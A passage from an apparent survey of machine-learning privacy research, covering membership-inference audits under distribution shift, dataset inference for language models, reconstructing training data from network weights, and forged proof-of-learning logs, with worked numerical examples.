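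Yang and colleagues call this score transport. One variant predicts only the average score for a given representation and assumes the spread around it stays the same. The other uses quantile regression to predict the whole distribution of scores.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first, invariance, is that non-members with the same representation have the same distribution of scores, whatever their source. This would fail if the representation captured a book's subject but not its age, and older prose were easier for the target model to predict. The second, overlap, is that the available non-members cover every region that contains training records. Without overlap, the auditor has to extrapolate from recent books to kinds of books that do not appear among them.

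Yang and colleagues checked the predictions against real non-members from the training distribution, which an auditor wouldn't have. These non-members scored about as predicted or higher. When the predicted scores are too low, the gap between members and non-members looks too large, and the audit overstates the leakage.

To estimate this error, the auditor tests the extrapolation on the recent books, which are known non-members. They sort these books by how far their representations lie in the direction of the old books, train the prediction on those farthest from the old books, and test it on those nearest, whose real scores they know. The error at that distance is the difference between the privacy bounds from predicted and real scores. The auditor repeats this for several distances, fits a line to the upper end of the errors, and subtracts the line's value at the actual distance between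 recent and old books from the bound given by the transported scores. If the transported scores give μ ≥ 0.8 and the line gives an error of up to 0.3, the auditor reports μ ≥ 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, an audit with matching non-members gave a lower bound of 0.76. When Yang and colleagues used heavily brightened photographs as non-members, the uncorrected bound rose to 1.51, and the quantile variant of their correction reduced it to 0.42. With CINIC-10 photographs, most of which come from ImageNet, the uncorrected bound was 2.00 and the corrected one was 0.59. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on arXiv papers from February 2023 and used papers from February 2026 as non-members. The two variants of their correction gave 1.37 and 1.39, compared with 1.49 for matching papers. In the same tests, the corrections by Cebere and colleagues often gave bounds near zero when the shift was large.

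Score transport gets these higher bounds by assuming more. Its guarantee requires that the real extrapolation error be no worse than the errors in the rehearsals at the same distance, which Yang and colleagues call a strong assumption that is hard to verify. The guarantee also compares the result only with an audit that uses matching non-members, not with the true leakage. Because neither variant was best everywhere, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting the higher of the two bounds. An auditor who does that should adjust the confidence level to avoid the mistake that Dorseuil and colleagues found in earlier audits.

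An auditor concerned only with label privacy can avoid comparing different inputs. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) proposes drawing a substitute label for each training record from another classifier's predictions, then testing whether an attacker can distinguish it from the label used in training. This audit doesn't depend on the input distribution, but its lower bound on privacy loss weakens as the distribution of substitute labels for each input moves away from the true one.

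### Pooling evidence over a whole dataset

Dataset inference pools weak evidence from many records to decide whether a developer used a collection. A novelist, for example, can test thousands of passages together without having to determine whether each one was used. Suppose membership raises a passage's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. For single passages, this gives an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. But the averages of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members will typically differ by 2.2 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce only about once in 80 tests.

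*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes how a court or other arbiter could use dataset inference. A writer gives the arbiter her published texts (the suspect set) and a held-out set of unpublished ones, such as drafts. The arbiter obtains token probabilities from the developer and calculates many membership scores for each passage, including the loss and Min-K%. The arbiter then trains a linear model on half of the passages to find the combination of scores that best separates the two sets. A statistical test on the other half gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the developer hadn't trained on the suspect texts.

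Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with texts from the Pile. With 1,000 passages, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part of the training data, and it was always above 0.5 when they compared two sets of non-members. But a threshold of 0.1 is lenient for a lawsuit, because it would lead to false accusations against up to one innocent developer in ten, even with a perfect held-out set.

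If the held-out set is imperfect, pooling passages makes the problem worse. If the author's drafts score a tenth of a standard deviation lower than her published texts because she hasn't polished them, the arbiter will see the same gap of 2.2 standard errors. With 10,000 passages in each set, the gap grows to 7 standard errors, and an innocent developer looks certain to be guilty.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, show how easily distribution shift can cause a false positive. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them to remove any trend over time, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of them. Dataset inference then wrongly indicated that the model had trained on other posts by the blogger, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A text classifier could hardly distinguish these posts from the held-out ones (AUC between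 0.52 and 0.59). Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets to the topics of individual posts. Passages from the same post share its topic, so 1,000 passages contain less independent evidence than the test assumes. They also point out that a dishonest author could deliberately submit an unsuitable held-out set.

A benchmark's official test set may also be unsuitable as a held-out set, because its questions can differ from the training questions in difficulty or style. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied dataset inference to OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They used the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as suspect sets and the test questions as held-out sets. The method flagged all three sizes of the model as having trained on both benchmarks, although none had.

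### Synthetic held-out texts

Zhao and colleagues tried to replace the missing held-out set with generated text. GPT-4 paraphrases did not work because a classifier recognised them with an AUC of 0.99, partly because they used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" too often. The researchers instead cut the author's texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tuned a language model on some of them. The model then wrote new endings for the remaining passages. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated ones as the held-out set. The classifier's AUC on these two sets was only 0.52.

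Even the small difference between real and generated endings caused false positives, so a calibration step compares two classifiers. One separates real from generated endings using the text alone, and the other also uses the target model's membership scores. If the developer didn't train on the texts, the scores should not improve the classification, so the arbiter accuses the developer only if the second classifier does significantly better.

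However, the target model's loss can help to recognise generated text even if the model never trained on the real endings. Generated text is usually easier to predict than human writing, so its loss is lower, whereas training lowers the loss on the real endings. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the second classifier use the scores only in the direction that training would produce, with lower loss pointing to the real endings. This wouldn't help with a generator whose text is unusually hard to predict.

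For the blogger, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts in the training set and 0.13 for posts outside it. With a threshold of 0.05, it also gave the right answer for all 16 tested parts of the Pile. Four of the non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at Maini and colleagues' threshold of 0.1.

Zarzecki and colleagues got worse results when they trained the generator on only 2,000 documents, about the size of a typical benchmark. A classifier could then recognise the generated endings with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. In tests with four kinds of text and four sizes of Pythia, the method detected none of the 16 cases in which the model had trained on the texts, and wrongly reported training in 4 of the 16 cases in which it had not. Zhao and colleagues had released synthetic texts from generators trained on nearly all the text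 of each kind. With these, the method gave no false positives but detected only 7 of the 16 cases of training. A novelist with only a few books may not have enough text for this approach.

### Checking against a model with other training data

In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) handle a poorly matched comparison set differently. A tabular foundation model receives a table with some labels filled in and predicts the missing ones without further training. To test whether such a model was trained on a particular table, the auditor changes the table in many ways and records how the predictions respond. For instance, the auditor might include rows with wrong labels, since a model trained on the table may still predict the correct ones. Wahdany and colleagues combined 678 such measurements.

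They then repeated the procedure on a "blind" model that hadn't trained on any of the tables. Any separation between members and non-members there must come from the tables themselves. The AUC for the model SAP-RPT-1-OSS was 0.99, compared with 0.69 for the blind model. For TabDPT, it was 0.70 against 0.61, and for two models that had learned mostly from synthetic tables, the difference was close to zero.

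Those figures apply to an internal auditor who already knows many members. An outsider who knows only non-members reached 0.65 on SAP-RPT-1-OSS, against 0.44 for the blind model. Wahdany and colleagues treat the difference of 0.21 as the real signal, but part of it comes from the blind model doing worse than chance. The check also works only if a shift would affect both models equally, which isn't guaranteed when their designs differ.

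A positive result may not mean that the developer used the owner's actual rows. Wahdany and colleagues still detected a membership signal when they trained a small model on artificial tables that reproduced only the column distributions and correlations of real ones.

### Members without comparable non-members

None of these corrections can measure leakage when members and non-members differ too much to be compared. Cebere and colleagues cite an earlier study that used emails from the energy company Enron as members and emails from a spam collection as non-members. Classifiers separated the two with an AUC of about 0.98. An uncorrected audit would have reported strong leakage, but with a correction the lower bound on leakage fell to zero, which means only that the audit couldn't measure it.

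They prove that an audit is impossible when the two groups don't overlap at all. In the books example, suppose the target model has a much lower loss on the old books than on the recent ones. It may have memorised the old books, or all older prose may be easier for it to predict. Both explanations fit every score the auditor can collect. A propensity correction will discard nearly all the guesses in this case. Score transport will still produce a number, but for the old books that number depends on the extrapolation, and rehearsals among recent books can't test whether the extrapolation holds for books from another period.

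Matching the training and held-out distributions isn't always enough. iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, contains bursts of nearly identical frames from the same camera. If a random split puts one frame in the training set and the next in the held-out set, the model will respond similarly to both, and the audit may find no leakage even though the model has memorised the scene. A propensity score can't reveal this, because each held-out frame looks like a typical member. The auditor has to know how the photographs were taken and keep each burst on one side of the split.

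For the books, the auditor needs non-members from before 2020, such as manuscripts that never appeared in print or online. These may still differ from published books in quality and editing, but the auditor could at least estimate that difference and correct for it.

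## Reconstructing a training set from a network's weights

Membership tests and audits start with a record that someone suspects was in the training set. An attacker with no such record must reconstruct the training data from the model. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) did this for small image classifiers in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, using the weights but no photographs or image generator. Their attack recovers individual training images, whereas generator-based attacks on face classifiers produce a face that represents a whole class. Later work has examined whether the weights alone identify the training images or whether the attack also relies on assumptions about those images.

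### An equation that the training data satisfy

The attack works on networks that sort inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Let Φ(x) be the output for input x of a network with weights θ. A positive output means class +1. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, further training keeps enlarging the weights, because larger outputs mean a lower loss. Theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that the proportions between the weights nevertheless settle down. Up to an overall scale, the weights approach a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem:

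minimise |θ|² / 2, subject to yᵢΦ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point xᵢ with label yᵢ.

A solution has the smallest weights for which the network outputs at least 1 on every training point in one class and at most −1 on every training point in the other. Points with an output of exactly 1 or −1 lie on the margin and are the hardest for the network to classify. The theorems assume logistic loss, very small training steps and a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks generally qualify if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer.

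At a stationary point, the weights satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These say that each training point has a number λᵢ, called its multiplier, such that:

- θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(x₁) + λ₂y₂∇Φ(x₂) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(xₙ);
- every λᵢ is zero or positive;
- λᵢ is zero unless xᵢ lies on the margin;
- yᵢΦ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point.

Here ∇Φ(x) is the gradient, which lists how much the output for x changes when each weight changes slightly. The weights are thus a weighted sum of the gradients at the training points on the margin.

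The attacker knows θ and can calculate the gradient at any input, so they can search for inputs and multipliers that make the equation true. They start with random candidates, at least twice as many as the training set might contain, and give half of them each label. They then adjust the candidates and multipliers to minimise

|θ − Σ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(xᵢ)|² + a penalty for negative λᵢ + a penalty for breaking the prior.

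Extra candidates don't interfere with the reconstruction, because their multipliers can be zero. The attack omits the last two KKT conditions because the trained weights are the solution scaled up by a factor the attacker doesn't know. ImpMIA, the membership attack by Golbari and colleagues, uses the same weighted sum but selects from a pool of real images instead of searching all possible inputs.

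Each weight gives one equation. Haim and colleagues' main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 4.1 million weights, while 500 CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. This surplus of equations is a reason to hope that only the real images satisfy them all, but Haim and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees it.

### What the attack recovered

In a test with 20 training points on a circle, the attack used no prior and recovered all 20 with some noise. Haim and colleagues then trained one network to distinguish animals from vehicles in 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and another to distinguish odd from even digits in 500 MNIST images. From each network, they recovered dozens of images that closely resemble training images.

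In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) counted a reconstruction as successful if it scored at least 0.4 against a training image on SSIM, a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images. They chose this threshold because pairs that met it looked alike to them. They recovered 40 of 500 training images from a two-class network and 101 of 500 from a ten-class network. The ten-class network probably yielded more because having more classes puts more images on a margin. They also recovered images from a network trained on 5,000 images and from a convolutional network trained with weight decay, which made reconstruction easier.

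The attack works best under unusual training conditions. Haim and colleagues started the first layer with tiny weights and trained the network for a million passes through the data. With ordinary starting weights, they showed results only for networks trained on 10 or 50 images, and the reconstructions were worse. Golbari and colleagues note that all such attacks have been limited to at most a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

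The attack's explicit prior for images seems very weak, since it only penalises pixel values outside the range from −1 to 1. But the researchers also used the real training images, which an outsider wouldn't have, to pick the best reconstructions. They ran the attack 100 times on each network with different settings, including the scale of the random starting candidates, which produced 100,000 candidates, and compared these with the training images. Many of the other candidates were noise, and an attacker would have to identify the good reconstructions without that comparison.

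### Merging and splitting training points

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that without a prior, the equation can have infinitely many solutions. It constructs new solutions by applying two operations to the real training set.

Both operations rely on the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network. Inputs on the same piece switch on the same units, so they have the same activation pattern, and their gradients have the form

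∇Φ(x) = Ax + c,

where the matrix A and the vector c are the same for all of them. Take two training points x₁ and x₂ with the same label and activation pattern. Their joint contribution to the weights is, apart from the sign of the label,

λ₁(Ax₁ + c) + λ₂(Ax₂ + c) = (λ₁ + λ₂)(Ax̄ + c), where x̄ = (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

A single point at the weighted average x̄, with multiplier λ₁ + λ₂, therefore contributes exactly as much as the two real points. Replacing the two points with this one is called a merge.

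A split does the reverse, replacing a point x with multiplier λ by two points on opposite sides of it, x + αν and x − βν, where ν is any direction and α and β are positive distances. The new multipliers are λβ/(α + β) and λα/(α + β). They add up to λ, and the weighted average of the new points is x, so the sum doesn't change, provided both new points have the same activation pattern and classification as x.

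Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, found similar ambiguity in two-layer networks with simpler units. If the units are linear, the KKT conditions determine only a weighted sum of the training points. If the units square their input, the conditions determine only a matrix of weighted products between coordinates. If the units cube their input or raise it to a higher power, the conditions determine the individual points on the margin, provided the network is wide enough and the points are independent and have length 1. A ReLU network is linear within each activation pattern, which is why an average can replace the points there.

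The equation can still contain precise information about a training point that is the only one with its pattern. In a two-layer ReLU network, let wⱼ be the incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ its bias and vⱼ its output weight. The KKT conditions give

wⱼ = vⱼ × (sum of λᵢyᵢxᵢ over the points that switch unit j on),
bⱼ = vⱼ × (sum of λᵢyᵢ over the same points).

Suppose units 1 and 2 are on for the same training points, except that x₅ switches on only unit 1. Then w₁/v₁ − w₂/v₂ equals λ₅y₅x₅, and b₁/v₁ − b₂/v₂ equals λ₅y₅. Dividing the first difference by the second gives x₅. If two training points switched on unit 1 but not unit 2, the same calculation would give their weighted average, and the attacker couldn't distinguish it from a single training point.

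### An example in three dimensions

Consider a network with two ReLU units and no biases,

Φ(x) = max(0, w₁·x) − max(0, w₂·x), with w₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w₂ = (−1, 0, 0).

Its training set has two points, (0.6, 0.8, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0, 0) with label −1. Both lie in the plane where the third coordinate is zero. The first activates only unit 1 and produces an output of 1, while the second activates only unit 2 and produces an output of −1. Both are on the margin, and all the KKT conditions hold with both multipliers equal to 1.

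We now replace the first point with two points, one 100 units above the plane and one 100 units below it, each with half the first point's multiplier. The table shows what each point contributes to the weights of unit 1.

| Point | Multiplier | Contribution to w₁ | Contribution to the output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 |
| Replacement: (0.6, 0.8, 100) | ½ | (0.3, 0.4, 50) | ½ |
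| Replacement: (0.6, 0.8, −100) | ½ | (0.3, 0.4, −50) | ½ |

The two replacements add up to the original. The network's output does not depend on the third coordinate, so it is 1 for both replacements, and they lie on the margin too. If the attacker splits the second training point in the same way, every KKT condition still holds, but every candidate is at least 100 units from every real point, and that distance could be a million instead.

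Refael and colleagues prove this in general for two-layer networks. If the training points don't span the whole input space, then for any distance r there is a set that satisfies all the conditions and has no point within r of any training point. This is because each unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training points. If no training point has any component in some direction, the weights have none either, so moving an input in that direction changes nothing in the network.

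### Why high-dimensional inputs leave room

A set of n points spans at most n independent directions. The 500 CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, so they leave at least 2,572 directions unused. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so any training set with fewer than 150,528 such photographs also leaves some directions unused.

Counting equations and unknowns is misleading here. If the network in the example had 1,000 units, there would be 1,000 equations for the third coordinate, one per unit. Each would require only that the third coordinates of the points that switch that unit on, weighted by their multipliers and labels, sum to zero. A pair of points at +100 and −100 satisfies all 1,000 equations, and so does a pair at +h and −h for any other h.

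Larger training sets may span the whole space but still be nearly flat in some directions. Pixels near the edge of a handwritten digit are almost always black, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. Let γ be the largest component that any training point has in the direction ν, which has length 1. Splitting a point x along ν works until some unit switches on or off. Moving x by a distance α changes the input to unit j by α(wⱼ·ν), so the unit switches at

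α = |wⱼ·x + bⱼ| / |wⱼ·ν|.

Because wⱼ is a weighted sum of training points, |wⱼ·ν| can't exceed γ|vⱼ|Σλᵢ. If training has satisfied the weighted-sum equation only to within an error ε, the limit is ε + γ|vⱼ|Σλᵢ. Both new points are therefore valid up to a distance of at least

min over units j of |wⱼ·x + bⱼ| / (ε + γ|vⱼ|Σλᵢ),

as long as the network still classifies them correctly. (The separate bound that Refael and colleagues print for ε = 0 leaves out |vⱼ|.) Suppose that for the limiting unit the numerator is 0.5 and |vⱼ|Σλᵢ is 10. With γ = 0.01 and ε = 0, the two points can be at least 5 units from x. With γ = 0.001, they can be at least 50 units away. Refael and colleagues also show that there is always a direction in which γ is no larger than the smallest singular value of the data matrix, a standard measure of the thickness of the data in their thinnest direction.

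The minimum is over all units, so a single unit close to switching can make the guaranteed distance tiny. In a wide network, some unit is likely to be close to switching for almost any input, so the bound guarantees large ambiguity only for very flat data.

The guaranteed distance grows as ε shrinks, and Refael and colleagues conclude that more thoroughly trained networks are harder to attack. Haim and colleagues, however, found that longer training improved their reconstructions. The two findings are compatible because the bound describes how far away alternative solutions can lie, and a search that starts at the right scale may still end near the real images.

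### Searching with the wrong prior

Refael and colleagues tested how much the starting scale matters. They placed 500 training points at random on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, labelled them by the sign of the first coordinate, and trained a two-layer network with 1,000 units. They then started the attack from candidates on spheres of different radii, as an attacker who was wrong about the data's range might. Every run ended with nearly the same value of the attack's objective, between 330 and 332. But the further the starting radius was from 1, the further even the five best reconstructions were from the training points.

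An attacker comparing these runs by their objective values could not pick the best one. The experiment doesn't show that the poor runs found exact alternative training sets, because an exact solution would have an objective of zero. Some of them may have got stuck during optimization.

A second experiment used the CIFAR-10 network of Haim and colleagues and images with a constant added to every pixel. With a constant of 0.5, the attack recovered vague features of a few training images, and with a constant of 5 it recovered nothing recognisable. The reconstructions looked like averages of several training images, as expected from merging.

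However, Refael and colleagues adjusted the biases of the network's first layer so that it would treat the shifted images as it had treated the originals, instead of retraining it on the shifted images. They argue that retraining would have led to the same network, but this isn't true in general. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input, so shifting the inputs changes how the weights move during training. The experiment on the sphere is better evidence, because the shifted images may not have satisfied the equation for the adjusted network, in which case the attack would have failed even with a perfect prior.

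### What a little knowledge rules out

Merging and splitting both fail if the attacker knows that all training inputs have the same length. A split point lies between its two replacements, and a point between two different points of equal length is shorter than both. In the example, the original point has length 1 and its replacements have length about 100. The valid pixel range can also rule out a split. If a pixel is black in every training image, one of the two replacements would have to be darker than black at that pixel.

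*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) proves that an attacker who knows the length of the inputs can reconstruct the training set of certain two-layer networks. The first layer stays random and turns each input into a list of features, and only the second layer is trained. Suppose the attacker also knows the subspace that the training points' features span, and the network has far more trained weights than the training set has input values. Then any set of inputs of the right length whose features span that subspace must lie close to the real training points.

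Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* that an exact solution of the attack's search problem has the same property in such networks if the networks are wide enough. They too assume inputs of a known length. They use smooth units instead of ReLUs, so their features aren't linear in the input.

Tansley and colleagues also show how an attacker can infer part of the prior from the model. Each training step changes the first-layer weights by a combination of training inputs, so the total change points only in directions that those inputs span. An attacker who knows the weights before and after training can estimate those directions and restrict the search to them. In tests on artificial data and CIFAR-10, this worked better than searching the whole input space. The attacker needs the starting weights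 because random starting weights normally point in all directions. Someone attacking a fine-tuned version of a public model may well have them.

In the three-dimensional example, the attacker could notice that both units have a weight of zero for the third coordinate and guess that the data lie in a plane. The guess would be right, but the pair at +100 and −100 fits the weights equally well. Refael and colleagues accept that an attacker might infer the data's domain from the model, but they leave open whether this is possible in general.

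This possibility weakens the suggested defence of shifting the training data by a secret amount. Suppose every training point had a third coordinate of 5 instead of 0, and the units had biases. The third weight of every unit would then be exactly 5 times its bias, by the formulas for wⱼ and bⱼ. An attacker could read the shift in any flat direction directly from the weights of a fully trained two-layer network.

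### Alternative data and retraining

The alternative sets satisfy the attack's equations, but Refael and colleagues don't show that training on them would produce the same weights. The same dataset can have many stationary points, and training might reach a different one. Suppose the network in the example had a spare third unit. If the training set included the two distant points, the network could use a separate unit for each. This would meet every constraint with |θ|²/2 at about 1.02, compared with 2 for the original weights, because a small weight is enough to output 1 at such a distant point. Training on the alternative set might well find these smaller weights. An attacker who retrained on each candidate set could perhaps reject some that satisfy the equations. Work on forged training records addresses the harder question of whether different data can lead to the same model through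 actual training steps.

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, repeatedly trained a classifier on candidate images, compared its weights with the target's, and adjusted the images to reduce the difference. They attacked two-class CIFAR-10 classifiers and started the search from three kinds of image. The table shows the final squared distance between the target's weights and those of the retrained classifier.

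| Starting images | No hidden layer | One hidden layer | Images at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 | Noise |
| The real training images | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | The training images, or close to them |
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 0.0030 | 0.0064 | The same other images |

For both classifiers, noise produced weights closer to the target's than the real training images did. This is evidence that very different data can produce nearly the same weights in small networks. It is hard to judge how close these weights are without knowing the distance for a classifier trained on unrelated images and not adjusted to match.

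False reconstructions can also look convincing. Runkel and colleagues ran the attack by Buzaglo and colleagues with a carefully chosen starting scale and picked five reconstructions of similar visual quality. Four were among the ten closest to real training images, but the fifth ranked 51st and didn't resemble any. Without the training set, a viewer couldn't have identified the false one. With a standard starting scale, at most three reconstructions resembled natural images. When the search started from other CIFAR-10 photographs, most of the results were those same photographs, although one real training image also appeared.

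The same doubt applies to a more ambitious claim. *Network Inversion for Extreme-Case Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2026) reports reconstructing samples very similar to the training data from classifiers with many classes, varied designs and much larger training sets. The method uses no auxiliary data, no pretrained models and no "unobvious priors", and the paper measures success by SSIM. A high score shows that a reconstruction resembles some training image, but a typical handwritten 3 also resembles many 3s outside the training set. The reconstructions would show that the method recovers training records only if they were closer to the training images than to held-out images from the same source. Refael and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the claim, because obvious priors, such as the valid pixel range, can exclude distant alternatives.

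### Attackers who can only send queries

An attacker with black-box access faces at least as much ambiguity as one with the weights. The weights determine every answer the model gives, so if two training sets are consistent with the weights, the attacker cannot use queries to determine which one the developer used. More queries or more precise scores can at best reveal the weights.

Haim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could first extract the weights with queries and then reconstruct the training data from them. Exact extraction of a ReLU network doesn't determine the scale of each unit, but for a two-layer network the KKT conditions do, because they imply vⱼ² = |wⱼ|² + bⱼ² for every unit. A copy trained on the attacker's own queries to give similar answers wouldn't be enough, because reconstruction would be more likely to recover those queries than the developer's data.

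### Attacks with a proof

In *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) prove that two-layer networks leak information about their training data in two settings. They assume that the network satisfies the KKT conditions exactly.

When the inputs are single numbers, the network's output is piecewise linear, with a kink at −bⱼ/wⱼ for each unit. If two units with the same sign of wⱼ are on for exactly the same training points, the formulas for wⱼ and bⱼ give them the same kink. So if their kinks differ, a training point on the margin must lie between them. Among any three neighbouring kinks, two belong to units with the same sign, so the two segments between the three kinks contain at least one such point. The output crosses the positive and negative margin values at most once each per segment, which leaves at most four candidates.

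Segments that run flat along the margin need a separate argument, which assumes that the weights are a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem, that some unit is on for every training point, and that the attacker knows the margin value. Under these assumptions, the attacker can produce a finite list in which at least a quarter of the entries are real training points, regardless of the size of the training set or the network.

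One-dimensional data have no unused direction along which to split a point undetected. On a sloping segment, splitting a point changes the network's output at both halves, so an attacker who knows the margin value can reject them. The attack by Haim and colleagues doesn't check candidates against the margin value.

The other setting is membership inference in high dimensions. Smorodinsky and colleagues assume that the training points are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two points, multiplied by the number of points, is still much smaller than their squared lengths. For example, random points in 10,000 dimensions with coordinates of typical size 1 have squared lengths of about 10,000 and inner products of about 100. With 20 training points, 20 × 100 is 2,000, well below 10,000.

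The network's output for an input x is a weighted combination of the inner products between x and the training points. A training point has a large inner product with itself, and the proof shows that the network's output for it is exactly at the margin. A new point from the same distribution has only small inner products with the training points, and the network's output for it is much closer to zero. An attacker who knows the margin value can therefore test whether a record was in the training set with a single query, and can learn that value from one leaked training point.

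The effect seems to extend beyond the conditions of the proof. Smorodinsky and colleagues trained networks on 20 points drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, then tested them on 5,000 new points. The theory suggests at least 400 dimensions are necessary, but nearly all the new points fell below the margin with 100 dimensions, and about 80% did with 20. They also report the effect in deeper networks and on MNIST.

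High dimensions therefore make it easier to check a given record but harder to reconstruct one from nothing. The membership proof covers only records that are training points or new draws from the training distribution. In the three-dimensional example, the artificial point (0.6, 0.8, 100) gives an output of exactly 1, like the training point it replaced. A test based on the output would wrongly classify it as a member, and an attacker would need to know something about the data to exclude it.

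## Forged training records: different data, same model

An attacker who has only a model's final weights may be unable to tell which of several training sets produced them. A developer could try to show which one did with a record of the training run. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed such a record, the proof-of-learning log, so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves rather than stolen it. But a developer can alter the log to show the same model learning from different data.

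### Replaying a training run

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights with one small batch of records at a time:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch),

where the gradient is that of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The log contains the batches, the training settings and the weights at intermediate points. To check a step, a verifier starts from the weights before it, trains on the recorded batch, and measures the distance between the result and the next weights in the log. The step passes if this distance is below a tolerance ε.

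The tolerance exists because computers round. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer does the addition first and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Graphics cards order such operations for speed, so two honest runs of the same step can give slightly different weights.

A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent the entire training log, but the model's owner has the real log and needs to change only the steps that used an unwelcome data record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this kind of change forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

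### Swapping a batch

Forging is possible because a step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. Suppose a hospital trains a model with two weights, a and b, to predict how many days a patient will stay:

days = a × (earlier visits) + b.

The loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at zero. The gradient for one patient is then −(visits × days) for a and −days for b.

| Batch | Patients | Average gradient for a | Average gradient for b |
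|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1 visit, 4 days; 3 visits, 2 days | (−4 − 6) / 2 = −5 | (−4 − 2) / 2 = −3 |
| Forged | 0 visits, 1 day; 2 visits, 5 days | (0 − 10) / 2 = −5 | (−1 − 5) / 2 = −3 |

With η = 0.1, either batch changes a to 0.5 and b to 0.3. A verifier who replays the step with the forged patients finds no error. The weights differ at the next step, so the hospital needs a new substitute whenever one of the original patients appears again.

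In a real network, the averages have to match for thousands or millions of weights at once, so the forger settles for a near match. Thudi and colleagues' method is simple:

1. Draw records at random from the training set, leaving out the unwanted one.
2. Assemble many candidate batches from them.
3. Calculate the update from each candidate and keep the batch whose result is closest to the weights in the log.

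Large batches from the same distribution make this easy, because their averages all lie close to the same point. Let m be the mean gradient over the distribution and σ² the variance of a single record's gradient, summed over all weights. The average over b independent records has a variance of σ²/b, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(distance from m ≥ r) ≤ σ² / (b × r²).

If σ = 1 and b = 1,000, at least 90% of batches have averages within 0.1 of m. Any two of these averages differ by at most 0.2, even if the batches share no records. With a learning rate of 0.01, the resulting weights differ by at most 0.002. A larger pool gives the forger more batches from which to choose the best match. If the pool came from a different distribution, its averages would gather around a different mean, and larger batches wouldn't remove that difference. The owner avoids this problem because the rest of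 the training set comes from the same distribution.

Thudi and colleagues forged steps in the training of a small network on MNIST digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. When they drew only from 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. They also prove that an owner who can choose the batch size and draw unlimited records from the distribution can meet any error tolerance above zero.

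### Answering an accusation with a log

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, use forging as a defence against membership inference. A model owner accused of training on a record produces what they call a proof of repudiation, a training log that omits the record. The log is meant to show that the owner could have obtained practically the same model without the record.

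The tests used one network for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, with batches of 100 and 200 candidates for each forged batch. Reusing forged batches across many records cut the number of gradient calculations more than a thousandfold. A model then trained on the forged batches had slightly different final weights from the original's.

Kong and colleagues required the weights to be close, without setting a fixed numerical limit on that difference, and checked whether five membership attacks gave the same results on both models. They report logs that are valid by this standard for at least 98.8% of MNIST records and 87.8% of CIFAR-10 records. LiRA, the attack that compares a target with shadow models, classified the disputed record differently on the two models in at most 0.08% of MNIST cases and 0.63% of CIFAR-10 cases.

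These figures would be more informative alongside the same comparison for models honestly retrained without the record, since a weak attack might often give the same result for those too. The forged model also depends on the disputed record, because the owner chose its batches to imitate the record's effect. The record can therefore still influence the model even though it never appears in the log.

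Forging fails for unusual records and is easiest for typical ones, whose membership is already the hardest to infer. In logistic regression, for example, a record's gradient is the record itself multiplied by a number. If every other record lies in one plane and the disputed one lies outside it, none of them can produce the same gradient on its own. Kong and colleagues conclude that people who are poorly represented in the data, such as members of minorities, remain exposed to membership inference.

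The defence also has practical problems. An accuser who knows the size of the original training set can reject a log that is one record short. Showing the log would reveal everyone else's data, so the owner would need a trusted verifier or a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic way to prove that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs.

### Comparing forgery with honest error

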